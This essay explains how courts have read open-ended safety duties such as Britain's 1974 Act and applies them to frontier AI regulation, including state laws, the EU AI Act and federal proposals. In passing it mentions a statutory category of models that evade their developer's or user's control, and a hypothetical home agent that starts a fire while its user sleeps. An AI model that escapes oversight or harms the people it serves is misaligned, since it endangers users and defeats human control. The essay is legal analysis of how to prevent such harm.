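# How courts have read open-ended duties to prevent harm, and what that means for AI

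## Duties that name a result and leave the means open

An open-ended legal duty names a result or a level of care without listing the steps to take. Safety law has many such duties. British employers must keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", American employers must keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards, and in most common-law countries drivers, doctors and manufacturers must take reasonable care not to injure others. Legislatures or judges write the general words, and courts and regulators then decide, case by case, what those words required of a particular firm at a particular time.

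Legislators who want to prevent catastrophic harm from AI can choose between duties of this sort and detailed rules. They are mainly concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Suppose a clause, here called the "sample duty", requires a developer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its frontier models do not expose people to a risk of catastrophic harm. The clause doesn't mention testing, security or when to release a model, so a lawyer advising a developer would have to turn to half a century of judgments on similar clauses in other industries.

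### Rules, results and care

A detailed rule specifies the precaution itself, such as a guard of a certain height around a certain machine, so an inspector can check it with a tape measure. But it covers only the dangers its drafters had in mind, or that judges think they had in mind. British factory law, for example, required employers to fence dangerous parts of machinery securely, but from 1897 the courts held that the fence had to keep the worker's body out of the machine and did not have to stop fragments from flying out. Lord Robens and colleagues (1972), in *Safety and Health at Work*, the report of a government inquiry, thought the judges' logic was probably sound and found it scarcely credible that Parliament had left the law that way for over 70 years. A worker hit by a fragment could still sue in negligence if the danger was foreseeable, but the employer had not broken the fencing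 rule.

A duty to ensure that people face no risk covers both flying metal and trapped hands, and it would cover a machine that nobody had invented when the duty became law. But nobody can check compliance by measuring, as they could if the law set a specific distance.

Open-ended duties also differ in how much they demand. A firm breaches an absolute duty whenever it fails to achieve the required result, however careful it was, but it breaches a duty to take care only if it did less than a careful firm would have done in the circumstances. *Reasonable practicability*, Exall's guide to Britain's 2007 construction safety regulations (replaced in 2015), shows that one regulation can contain both absolute and qualified duties. Contractors had to keep a site in good order so far as was reasonably practicable. The same regulation banned timber with projecting nails that were a source of danger,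 and trying to comply was no defence.

The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" puts a duty somewhere between those extremes. The employer must ensure a result, and the law excuses a shortfall only where the burden of doing more was grossly out of proportion to the risk. The European Commission challenged this excuse before the European Court of Justice, arguing that the British wording fell short of a 1989 EU directive that obliged employers to ensure workers' safety without any such qualifier. The Commission conceded that no workplace is free of all risk, and that an employer might decide after a proper assessment that some risks were too small to need precautions, but argued that the employer should still be liable if an accident happened. The Court held that the Commission had not made out its case, and the British wording remained in force.

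### Why Britain chose general duties

By 1970 Britain had a lot of detailed safety law, but about 1,000 people still died at work each year. That May the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee of inquiry under Lord Robens, a former Labour minister and then chairman of the National Coal Board. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that his appointment was controversial because of his conduct after the 1966 Aberfan disaster, when a coal tip slid onto the village.

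The committee's first complaint was that there was too much law, with nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. Some of the rules still in force were obsolete, including 1903 regulations on cutting files by hand and rules for a way of making lead compounds that the industry had abandoned. New factory regulations took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen.

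A more serious criticism was that the rules did not cover most accidents. In 1966 a team of factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months. They traced only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to a clear breach of regulations, and they thought further regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents had to do with habits of work, untidy sites and human error. This is good evidence that detailed rules did not cover the most common accidents, but weaker evidence for general duties, since a duty on the employer would not obviously make sites tidier either. The committee in effect replied that a general duty would cover training, supervision and the organisation of work, which the old rules about guards and ventilation mostly did not.

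The committee also reported evidence in favor of detailed regulations. After Britain introduced them for power presses in 1965, reported accidents at the presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee could not demonstrate that the regulations caused the fall, but it found the figures hard to dispute. It concluded that the choice between a binding regulation and a voluntary code should depend on whether the problem and the remedy can both be described precisely and are unlikely to change soon. The choice should also depend on whether a good code exists or could soon exist. Power presses meet the conditions for a regulation. The committee was much less sure about the new chemicals then entering industry, or about the explosive and flammable materials that firms had begun to store on a scale unknown ten years before.

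So the committee proposed a single Act that would open with the basic duties of employers and employees. There would be fewer regulations, which would mostly state objectives, and the technical detail would go into codes of practice that officials and industry could revise quickly. The basic duties would apply even where no regulation did, and an inspector could consider a workplace as a whole.

Some lawyers told the committee that this would only write down what the common law already required. The committee answered that few laymen knew the common law. According to Ashton, the Trades Union Congress opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and warned that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breach of general duties. The final scheme partly addressed this concern by keeping detailed regulations beneath the general duties, and the unions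 joined the employers' confederation in pressing the government to legislate quickly.

The result was the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of their own staff, so far as is reasonably practicable. It lists plant and systems of work, the handling of substances, training, supervision and the state of the premises as examples, which do not narrow the general duty. Under section 3(1), an employer must "conduct his undertaking in such a way as to ensure ..." that outsiders whom the business may affect "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". An undertaking is roughly a business, and the outsiders may be customers, contractors or people walking past. The subsection does not specify any hazard, industry or precaution. The sample duty for AI developers copies it closely.

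*R v AH Ltd* (2021), a Court of Appeal case, is an example of how prosecutors use section 3(1). A nursing-home resident died after scalding water entered the bath in which two carers were washing her. Prosecutors charged the company with failing to run the home so that residents faced no risk of scalding, so far as was reasonably practicable. The Act does not mention baths, so the prosecutors themselves specified that the home should have fitted the right kind of temperature-limiting valve, serviced it, and trained its staff properly. The company and one of its directors pleaded not guilty, and the 2021 ruling dealt only with a preliminary point about proof.

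### The same drafting in America and online

Congress enacted a duty of this type in 1970, four years before the British Act. Section 5 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, now in the US Code as *Duties of employers and employees* (2022), begins with the General Duty Clause. It requires each employer to provide work and a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring its employees, or are likely to do so. The next paragraph also requires employers to follow the government's detailed safety standards.

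The clause is narrower than section 3(1) because it protects only employees and concerns only grave harm from "recognized" hazards. It is a backstop for hazards that no standard covers, whereas in Britain the general duties come first and the regulations fill them in. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* gives heat-related illness and violence against health-care workers as examples of such hazards.

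The British version later spread well beyond the workplace. In 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former official who had been a driving force behind the communications regulator Ofcom, began to argue for a statutory duty of care on social media companies. In *Internet Harm Reduction* (2019), they wrote that they were drawing on the established approach of health and safety legislation, which sets an outcome without specifying the mechanisms.

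Woods and Perrin's fuller paper of April 2019, *Online harm reduction*, compares a platform to a building open to the public. They argued that a company should protect people from reasonably foreseeable harm on its platform, because what happens there results from the company's choices about software, terms of service and spending on enforcement. Companies would choose the means because they know their own systems. Woods and Perrin also noted that online services update their software almost continuously, so rules could become obsolete much faster than in the industries the Robens committee worried about. They thought the duties in the 1974 Act still worked well, partly because a competent regulator had kept their application up to date. For platforms they proposed a cycle in which the regulator and the company agree on a test for a harm, and the company runs it, spends money to reduce the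 harm, and tests again.

The analogy with factories is imperfect. An amputated finger is easy to identify, and its cause is usually clear. Woods and Perrin's list of harms included harassment, emotional harm and damage to democracy, and they accepted that research on social media often showed a correlation with harm but could not establish the cause. They relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act on good evidence of harm before the science is certain. Whether a court would accept such evidence as proof of a "risk" is a separate question.

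The British government adopted the approach in a 2019 White Paper. Carnegie UK Trust, the charity that had published the proposal, said it was still at the core of the Online Safety Bill, which became law in 2023. The charity's own *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* was a short framework that left much to Ofcom. Parliament's version is far longer and has many separate duties, so the 1974 Act's influence is easier to see in the law's basic idea than in its wording.

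### Enforcement and proof

The duty is what the law requires of the defendant, and towards whom, and the breach is the failure to do it. A company breaches section 3(1) by exposing people to the risk, so it can commit the offence even if nobody has been hurt. Somebody who sues for compensation must also show that the breach caused an injury.

Under section 33 of the 1974 Act, a breach of the general duties is a crime, for which a company can face a fine and an individual up to two years in prison. Directors are also liable if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect. The Robens committee had doubts about prosecution because it thought that most breaches came from carelessness, ignorance or poor supervision, and that prosecutions took a long time to put anything right. It wanted criminal charges only for flagrant, wilful or reckless conduct.

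The committee preferred orders from the regulator. It cited a London asbestos firm that inspectors had visited many times between 1953 and 1968. The inspectors knew that conditions there were bad, but they prosecuted the firm only once, successfully, in 1964, and apparently never asked a court to order it to fix them. Some of its employees later won very substantial damages for asbestosis. The committee proposed that inspectors be able to issue improvement notices, which require a firm to correct a fault by a certain date, and prohibition notices, which stop dangerous work, at once if necessary. Parliament adopted both. The committee also supported licensing, where a firm needs permission before it starts, but only for high-hazard activities such as storing explosives. It feared that wider licensing would encourage people to think that safety was the licensing authority's job.

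Another route is the civil penalty, a fine without a criminal conviction. Woods and Perrin wanted large fines, set as a proportion of turnover as in data protection and competition law, partly because they were wary of strong criminal sanctions where free speech is at stake.

Finally, some safety duties let an injured person sue for damages. The 1974 Act gives no right to sue for breach of its general duties, so injured people usually rely on negligence. Woods and Perrin likewise proposed a duty of care that individuals could not sue under. Where victims can sue for breach of a safety rule, their cases shape how courts read it. The Robens committee noted that most of the difficult rulings on factory law came from compensation claims, in which employers' insurers had strong reason to argue that the rule did not apply.

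The route also affects how a case is proved. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence leaves a fact in doubt, and the standard of proof is how sure the court must be. In a criminal trial the prosecution normally bears the burden and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil claim the claimant normally bears it and need only show that a fact is more likely than not to be true. A court that thought it 70 per cent likely that a firm had ignored a serious danger should find that fact proved in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial. Legislatures can move the burden, and section 40 of the 1974 Act makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

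A court applying the sample duty would therefore have to settle three questions:

- **What counts as a risk?** A model might give dangerous help with a weapon in a laboratory test when nobody has ever used it that way. The court would have to decide whether the developer had already exposed people to a risk.
- **How much must the developer do about it?** Another round of testing might delay a release by two months, and a stronger safeguard might make the model less useful to every customer.
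- **Who has to prove it?** The prosecution might have to show that a further precaution was feasible, or the developer might have to show that it was not. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's hands either way.

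## What the law now asks of frontier AI developers

No American statute gives frontier developers a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm, like the duty to prevent accidents that the 1974 Act gives British employers. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but these laws mostly require developers to publish a safety framework (an account of how they test for and limit severe risks), follow it, and report serious incidents. The European Union also requires developers to reduce those risks. Some American bills would have required this too, and senators were discussing the idea again in September 2026.

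Suppose, for example, that a developer tests how useful a new model would be to hackers and gets mixed results. It decides against adding a further safeguard that would cost $20 million and releases the model. Criminals later use the model to shut down hospital systems, and patients die. Under the sample duty, which is also fictional, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have paid for the safeguard.

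### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work). They must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days if they change it materially. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they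 use internally, normally every three months.

New York and Illinois copied most of this, including the thresholds. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, but amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules on reporting and publication.

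The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read the documents without redactions and must have no financial interest in the company. Morrison Foerster's memo *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the requirement as the first of its kind in the country. New York's original bill had a similar provision, but legislators removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

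| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
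| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In all three states a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Victims cannot sue for the penalties in the table, but the laws leave other legal duties intact, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

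These laws do not set how safe a model must be. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but no official can reject the approach as too weak. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, under which companies disclose information and the public judges it. But a patient in one of the hospitals did not choose the model and could not have avoided it by reading the developer's website.

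In the hospital case, California's Attorney General would have to start from the developer's own framework. If the framework promised added safeguards whenever cyber tests gave mixed results, the developer broke the law by releasing the model without them. If it left the decision to senior managers, and they considered the results before approving the release, the developer probably complied. Specific promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives developers a reason to be vague. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but a vague statement can be true.

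Even if the developer had promised the safeguard, the penalty for breaking that promise would be at most $1 million, a twentieth of what the safeguard cost, unless the state could prove several violations. That is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might cost it more in lost business.

The hospital attack might also fall outside the laws altogether. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

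- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.

If the criminals directed the model step by step, a person was overseeing it. The statutes do not specify whose oversight counts, so a court might decide that the criminals' supervision takes the attack outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer might then not even have to report the deaths, because harm of this kind counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it comes from a catastrophic risk.

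SB 53 does mention something like a duty to prevent harm in its opening findings, where the Legislature declared that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. New York's bill repeats the sentence. But it only states what legislators believed, and neither measure penalizes a developer for taking less than due care.

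John Bailey, who compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The Robens committee had the same worry and proposed general duties in response. Bailey's argument is a good reason not to write a detailed list of safeguards into a statute, but it doesn't count against an open-ended duty. Anyone who prefers transparency to a general duty needs another reason, such as the cost of uncertainty to developers or doubts about whether judges can assess AI safety.

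### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The closest thing to an open-ended duty in force is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the American states set their threshold at 10²⁶.

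Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. Systemic risk covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where the harm can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't depend on whether a human was supervising the model.

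These obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models put on the market before the obligations began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, fifteen times the price of the safeguard in the hospital case.

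In that case the Commission could ask whether the developer had mitigated the risk of cyber misuse, whatever its own framework promised. The developer would reply that it had tested the model and installed other safeguards, and that "mitigate" means reduce, not eliminate. The Article does not say how far a provider must go. It has no equivalent of "so far as is reasonably practicable" and does not mention cost. Developers can point to an official code of practice to show that they comply, which makes the duty more definite for those that sign it.

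### Duties that legislators gave up

Before SB 53, California nearly adopted a duty of reasonable care for AI developers. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm. It would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even if the model only gave precise instructions for the attack.

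A court applying SB 1047 to the hospital case would have had to decide whether a careful developer with mixed test results would have released the model without the extra safeguard. That question is much closer to the one a court would face under the sample duty than anything in SB 53 is. The sample duty is still stricter than SB 1047, because reasonable care does not weight the balance in favor of safety.

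Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. He then convened experts to work out a policy, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts, and SB 53 followed a year later. Despite his objection, SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them, but the Legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care. Liability for developers had been among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the main state bills of 2025 avoided it.

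New York also came close to imposing a general duty to implement safeguards. The legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, according to an essay in Lawfare that defended the bill. The Attorney General could have sued a developer for inadequate safeguards, and not only for failing to publish a safety protocol. When Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected in the accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and said that the legislature had agreed to changes. The amendments replaced the whole article with one modelled on SB 53 and dropped the general duty.

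Hochul's objection is a version of the fair-notice argument, that people must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. It may have been sincere, but any company would make the same argument against a duty it disliked. Legislators could have answered it with guidance or a code, but they removed the duty instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the American states around safety frameworks that developers write, publish and follow, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts along with the three enacted laws.

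### Proposals in Congress

Senate negotiators took up the general duty again in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report, cited two Senate aides who said the legislation would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role. A few days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, reported that senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which Reuters called a "duty of care". According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the secretary might also gain the power to block unsafe models, and the law would override state AI laws.

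These reports rest on what aides and a lobbyist told Reuters, not on a published text, and the exact wording of the duty would matter a lot. If the duty covered only known risks, the developer in the hospital case could argue that mixed test results had not made the risk known, much as an American employer can argue that a hazard was not "recognized". The power to request proof could help the government more than the duty itself, because the secretary could ask the developer to explain its refusal of the $20 million safeguard while it could still change its mind. Under the state laws, officials would receive or read summaries of the developer's risk assessments, but they could not make the developer show that its precautions were adequate.

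Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then circulated its own bill, and Politico published the leaked text on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter summary of Politico's story, adds that a federal judge would have to make that decision, and that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

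This is mainly a power to stop a dangerous model, and the word "imminent" makes it hard to use. Mixed results on a cyber test might show that criminals could someday misuse a model, but they would rarely show that an attack was about to happen, so the government probably could not have stopped the release in the hospital case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, said the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar complaints from other safety advocates, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

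Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (H.R. 9925, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, 2026). Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would require independent third-party assessment, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. The same objection applies to a federal duty of care. If Congress replaced the state laws with a duty that nobody enforced, developers would no longer have to meet the states' publication requirements and would have no definite obligation in their place.

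On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The principles are an outline for legislation, not a bill.

The Senate talks had produced no law by mid-November. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reported that members of the newly elected Congress were inclined toward heavy-handed regulation, but that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that wanted light regulation. House members who want a strict duty on developers would therefore need either the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

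### Strict liability

Some proposals would let developers choose their precautions but make them pay for the harm their systems cause. On the day Cantwell published the six principles, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, goes further in a model bill for legislators to copy. The bill would impose strict liability, which requires a defendant to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

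Under strict liability, the families in the hospital case would not have to show that the developer should have bought the safeguard. They would normally still have to show that the model caused the deaths, and the developer would probably argue that the criminals could have done the same with a different tool. A developer that expected to pay for such attacks would have a reason to buy the $20 million safeguard if it expected to save more than that in damages, and it knows more about its model than a judge would. But the incentive fades when the possible damages exceed everything the company owns, since a bankrupt company pays only part of what it owes, and this is a serious weakness in a law about catastrophes. Unlike the sample duty, strict liability would also give officials nothing to enforce until someone had suffered harm.

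## When a danger counts as a risk, and whether it must be foreseeable

To enforce the sample duty before a model had hurt anyone, officials would have to prove that a risk existed. Lawyers often confuse whether a risk existed with whether the company could have foreseen it. A corroded gas pipe under a street puts the people above it at risk even if every engineer believes the pipe is sound. Whether an explosion is foreseeable depends on what the engineers know, or would know if they did their jobs properly. Similarly, a model that can write a working attack on a hospital's computers has that ability on the day of its release, whether or not its developer has tested for it.

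English judges have disagreed for years about how much foreseeability matters in deciding whether a risk exists. The cases arose under section 2 of the 1974 Act, which protects employees, and section 3(1), which protects everyone else.

### The English cases from 1993 to 2011

Inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers at one of the Science Museum's buildings. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld their conviction. Lord Justice Steyn gave "risk" its ordinary meaning, which includes a mere possibility of danger. He said the trustees' narrower reading would make the Act much harder to enforce, including the sections that let inspectors issue improvement and prohibition notices. An inspector who had to show that the bacteria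 had reached the public could do little to prevent an outbreak.

In 2006, the Court of Appeal considered foreseeability in a case about an unexplained accident. Fred Cook and John Crimmins, experienced employees of Hatton Traffic Management (HTM), had to move a mobile lighting tower at some roadworks. Their training and a sign on the tower warned them to lower the lights first, but they moved it upright. It touched overhead power lines, and both men died. HTM wanted to tell the jury that it could not have foreseen this, and prosecutors argued that foreseeability was irrelevant. The judges sided with HTM. The law firm CMS explained in *Health and Safety at Work Act* that the judges thought foreseeability bore on how likely the accident was, and that a jury could consider that likelihood when deciding whether the company had done everything reasonably practicable. The judges did not hold that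 an unforeseeable danger is not a risk.

The jury acquitted HTM in 2008. In *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined*, CMS attributed the verdict to how pointless the men's decision was. Employers should expect people to take shortcuts, but dragging a three-quarter-tonne tower upright was if anything harder than lowering it. Few defendants can argue that an accident resulted from such a pointless act. In a 2014 appeal over a worker who broke an arm clearing a blocked roller, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that employers must control the risks from even a grossly careless employee, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2014). HTM's case would not help a developer charged over cybercrime much either, because criminals have an obvious reason to attack hospitals.

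In May 2008 the Court of Appeal held that some dangers are too ordinary to count as risks. A three-year-old at a private school had jumped from brick steps between two playgrounds, suffered a head injury, caught an infection in hospital and died. A jury convicted the headmaster, James Porter, under section 3(1). There had been no earlier accident on the steps in his 29 years at the school, according to a case report in Estates Gazette, and nobody suggested that they were badly built. The court quashed the conviction because the prosecution had not proved a real risk, as opposed to a fanciful or hypothetical one. The case summary *Regina v Porter* quotes Lord Justice Moses as saying that no objective standard separates the two, but that juries must consider certain factors. The lack of any earlier accident "in circumstances which occur day after day" would be highly relevant.

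The House of Lords, then the highest British court, adopted the word "material" that December in *R v Chargot*, after a dumper truck overturned on a farm and buried its driver. *Proving it in reverse* (Horlock and Snarr, 2009) describes the main dispute as whether the prosecution had to prove particular failures by the employer. Lord Hope also said that the Act covers material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones, and does not aim at an environment that is "entirely risk free". He described a material risk as one "which any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against".

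A trial judge took those last words to mean that prosecutors must prove the risk was foreseeable. A nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents had leaned through a 160-millimetre gap between an electric gate and its pillar and pressed the button inside that opened the gate. The gap narrowed as the heavy steel gate swung, and the gate crushed him. EGS, a small firm, had installed the electrical parts. Its director had seen the gap but had not thought of it as a hazard, a supplier said the button was commonly put there, and no standard forbade it. The judge stopped the case against EGS on this charge because he thought the risk was not foreseeable.

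In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009) the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was wrong and allowed the trial to resume. Prosecutors had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful. Juries might find it helpful to ask whether a reasonable person would have guarded against the risk, but the prosecution did not have to prove that separately. The judges added that it is "strictly inapt" to call a risk foreseeable, because a risk is a present danger that people may or may not have noticed. An accident can be unforeseeable, and a company can raise that in its defence.

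Two companies challenged this ruling in 2011. An employee of Tangerine Confectionery had climbed into a sweet-making machine to clear a blockage, and it restarted and killed him. New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) describes the other case, in which an agency worker was picking litter beside a main road while a colleague from the waste company Veolia drove a van behind him. The litter picker died when a lorry hit the van. Tangerine argued that it could not have foreseen that an employee would ignore the instruction to isolate the machine, and Veolia blamed bad driving by a member of the public.

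While Tangerine and Veolia waited for their appeals, the Supreme Court decided *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a compensation claim over industrial deafness, and held that foreseeability helps to determine whether a workplace is "safe". Lord Justice Hughes applied this to the 1974 Act. He said that the foreseeability of some danger helped to determine whether there was a material risk, but the prosecution did not have to show that the particular accident was foreseeable. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* quotes his view that the Act imposes "a duty on employers to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". Both companies lost. Anyone who thought about Tangerine's machine could see that it might crush a person inside it, whatever their reason for being there.

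### Where these judgments conflict

In *EGS* the court treated foreseeability as irrelevant to whether the prosecution had proved a material risk, but in *Tangerine* it was part of the inquiry. McManus and Balysz (2011), in *Sweet tangerine*, called this a softening in favor of defendants, but doubted that it would make a practical difference in most cases. Michael Veal, a solicitor who acted for the prosecution, accepted that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks, but asked how many risks are unforeseeable (Veal, in *Controlled risks*). The most likely way to reconcile the rulings is that prosecutors don't have to prove foreseeability as a separate element, but a jury may decide that there was no material risk if nobody could have anticipated any danger.

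Whether foreseeability helps to establish the risk or is only part of the defence hardly matters for gates and sweet machines, but it might matter a great deal for an AI model whose abilities surprised everyone. If foreseeability helps to establish the risk, a jury that is unsure whether the danger was foreseeable could acquit. If it is only part of the defence, the company has to show that it could not have known of the danger.

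Hughes's distinction between a danger and an accident helps with AI agents. Abungu (2026) imagines an agent that controls the appliances in a house, switches on the stove while the resident is asleep, and starts a fire. Perhaps nobody could have predicted when or why the agent would do this, but anyone who gives software control of a stove can foresee a fire. Under *Tangerine*, that would probably be enough.

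Porter's case is also hard to apply, because almost any danger looks ordinary if a lawyer describes it broadly enough. In 2009 a lorry killed Mary Whiting on a pedestrian crossing at Luton Airport. The firm that designed the crossing argued that road accidents are part of everyday life. In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina* (2015) the Court of Appeal replied that the question was whether this particular crossing exposed people to a material risk. The crossing was narrower than the minimum for a public zebra crossing, it had no give-way lines, and a gap in the railings let pedestrians step into the road beside it. The judges also saw merit in the prosecutor's warning that comparisons with equally dangerous places could start a "race to the bottom".

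Parliament can make foreseeability irrelevant to liability. In 2013 an Electricity North West linesman, John Flowers, was clearing ivy from a pole when he sawed through the belt that held him and fell to his death. Crimeline's *Electricity North West Ltd* recounts that the jury acquitted the company under the general duty but convicted it under a regulation that requires employers to plan work at height properly. The Court of Appeal held that the lack of a foreseeable risk was no defence to the planning charge but did matter to the sentence, and it reduced the £900,000 fine. A legislature worried about unexpected AI dangers could similarly add a strict duty to test models before release.

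### A conviction without an accident

Exolum Pipeline System, which runs Britain's main fuel pipelines, broke both general duties although nobody was injured. Thieves drilled into one of its pipes in a Lincolnshire wood in 2016, and the company sealed the hole with a temporary clamp. In March 2018 monitoring found more fuel in the groundwater and a resident noticed the smell, so managers sent a team to dig down to the clamp. Company policy was to lower the pressure and switch to a less flammable fuel when staff suspected a leak, but the managers left petrol in the pipe at high pressure. During the dig the supervisor rang to report a strong smell and a probable leak, and was told to carry on. The team found the clamp dripping like a tap, and Exolum evacuated them and made the pipe safe.

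Exolum argued that the danger was hypothetical, a mere "risk of a risk", because the leak that it actually had could not have caused a fire. The prosecution's experts explained that a failing seal could have let out far more petrol as the team uncovered it, and that the vapour could have ignited. In *Exolum Pipeline System Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2024) the Court of Appeal let the convictions stand, although it cut the total fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million. It was "pure chance" that the leak was not larger. Nor did it matter that senior managers had not expected a serious one, since whether a foreseeable risk exists is an objective question of fact. (The judges in *EGS* would have objected to the phrase "foreseeable risk".)

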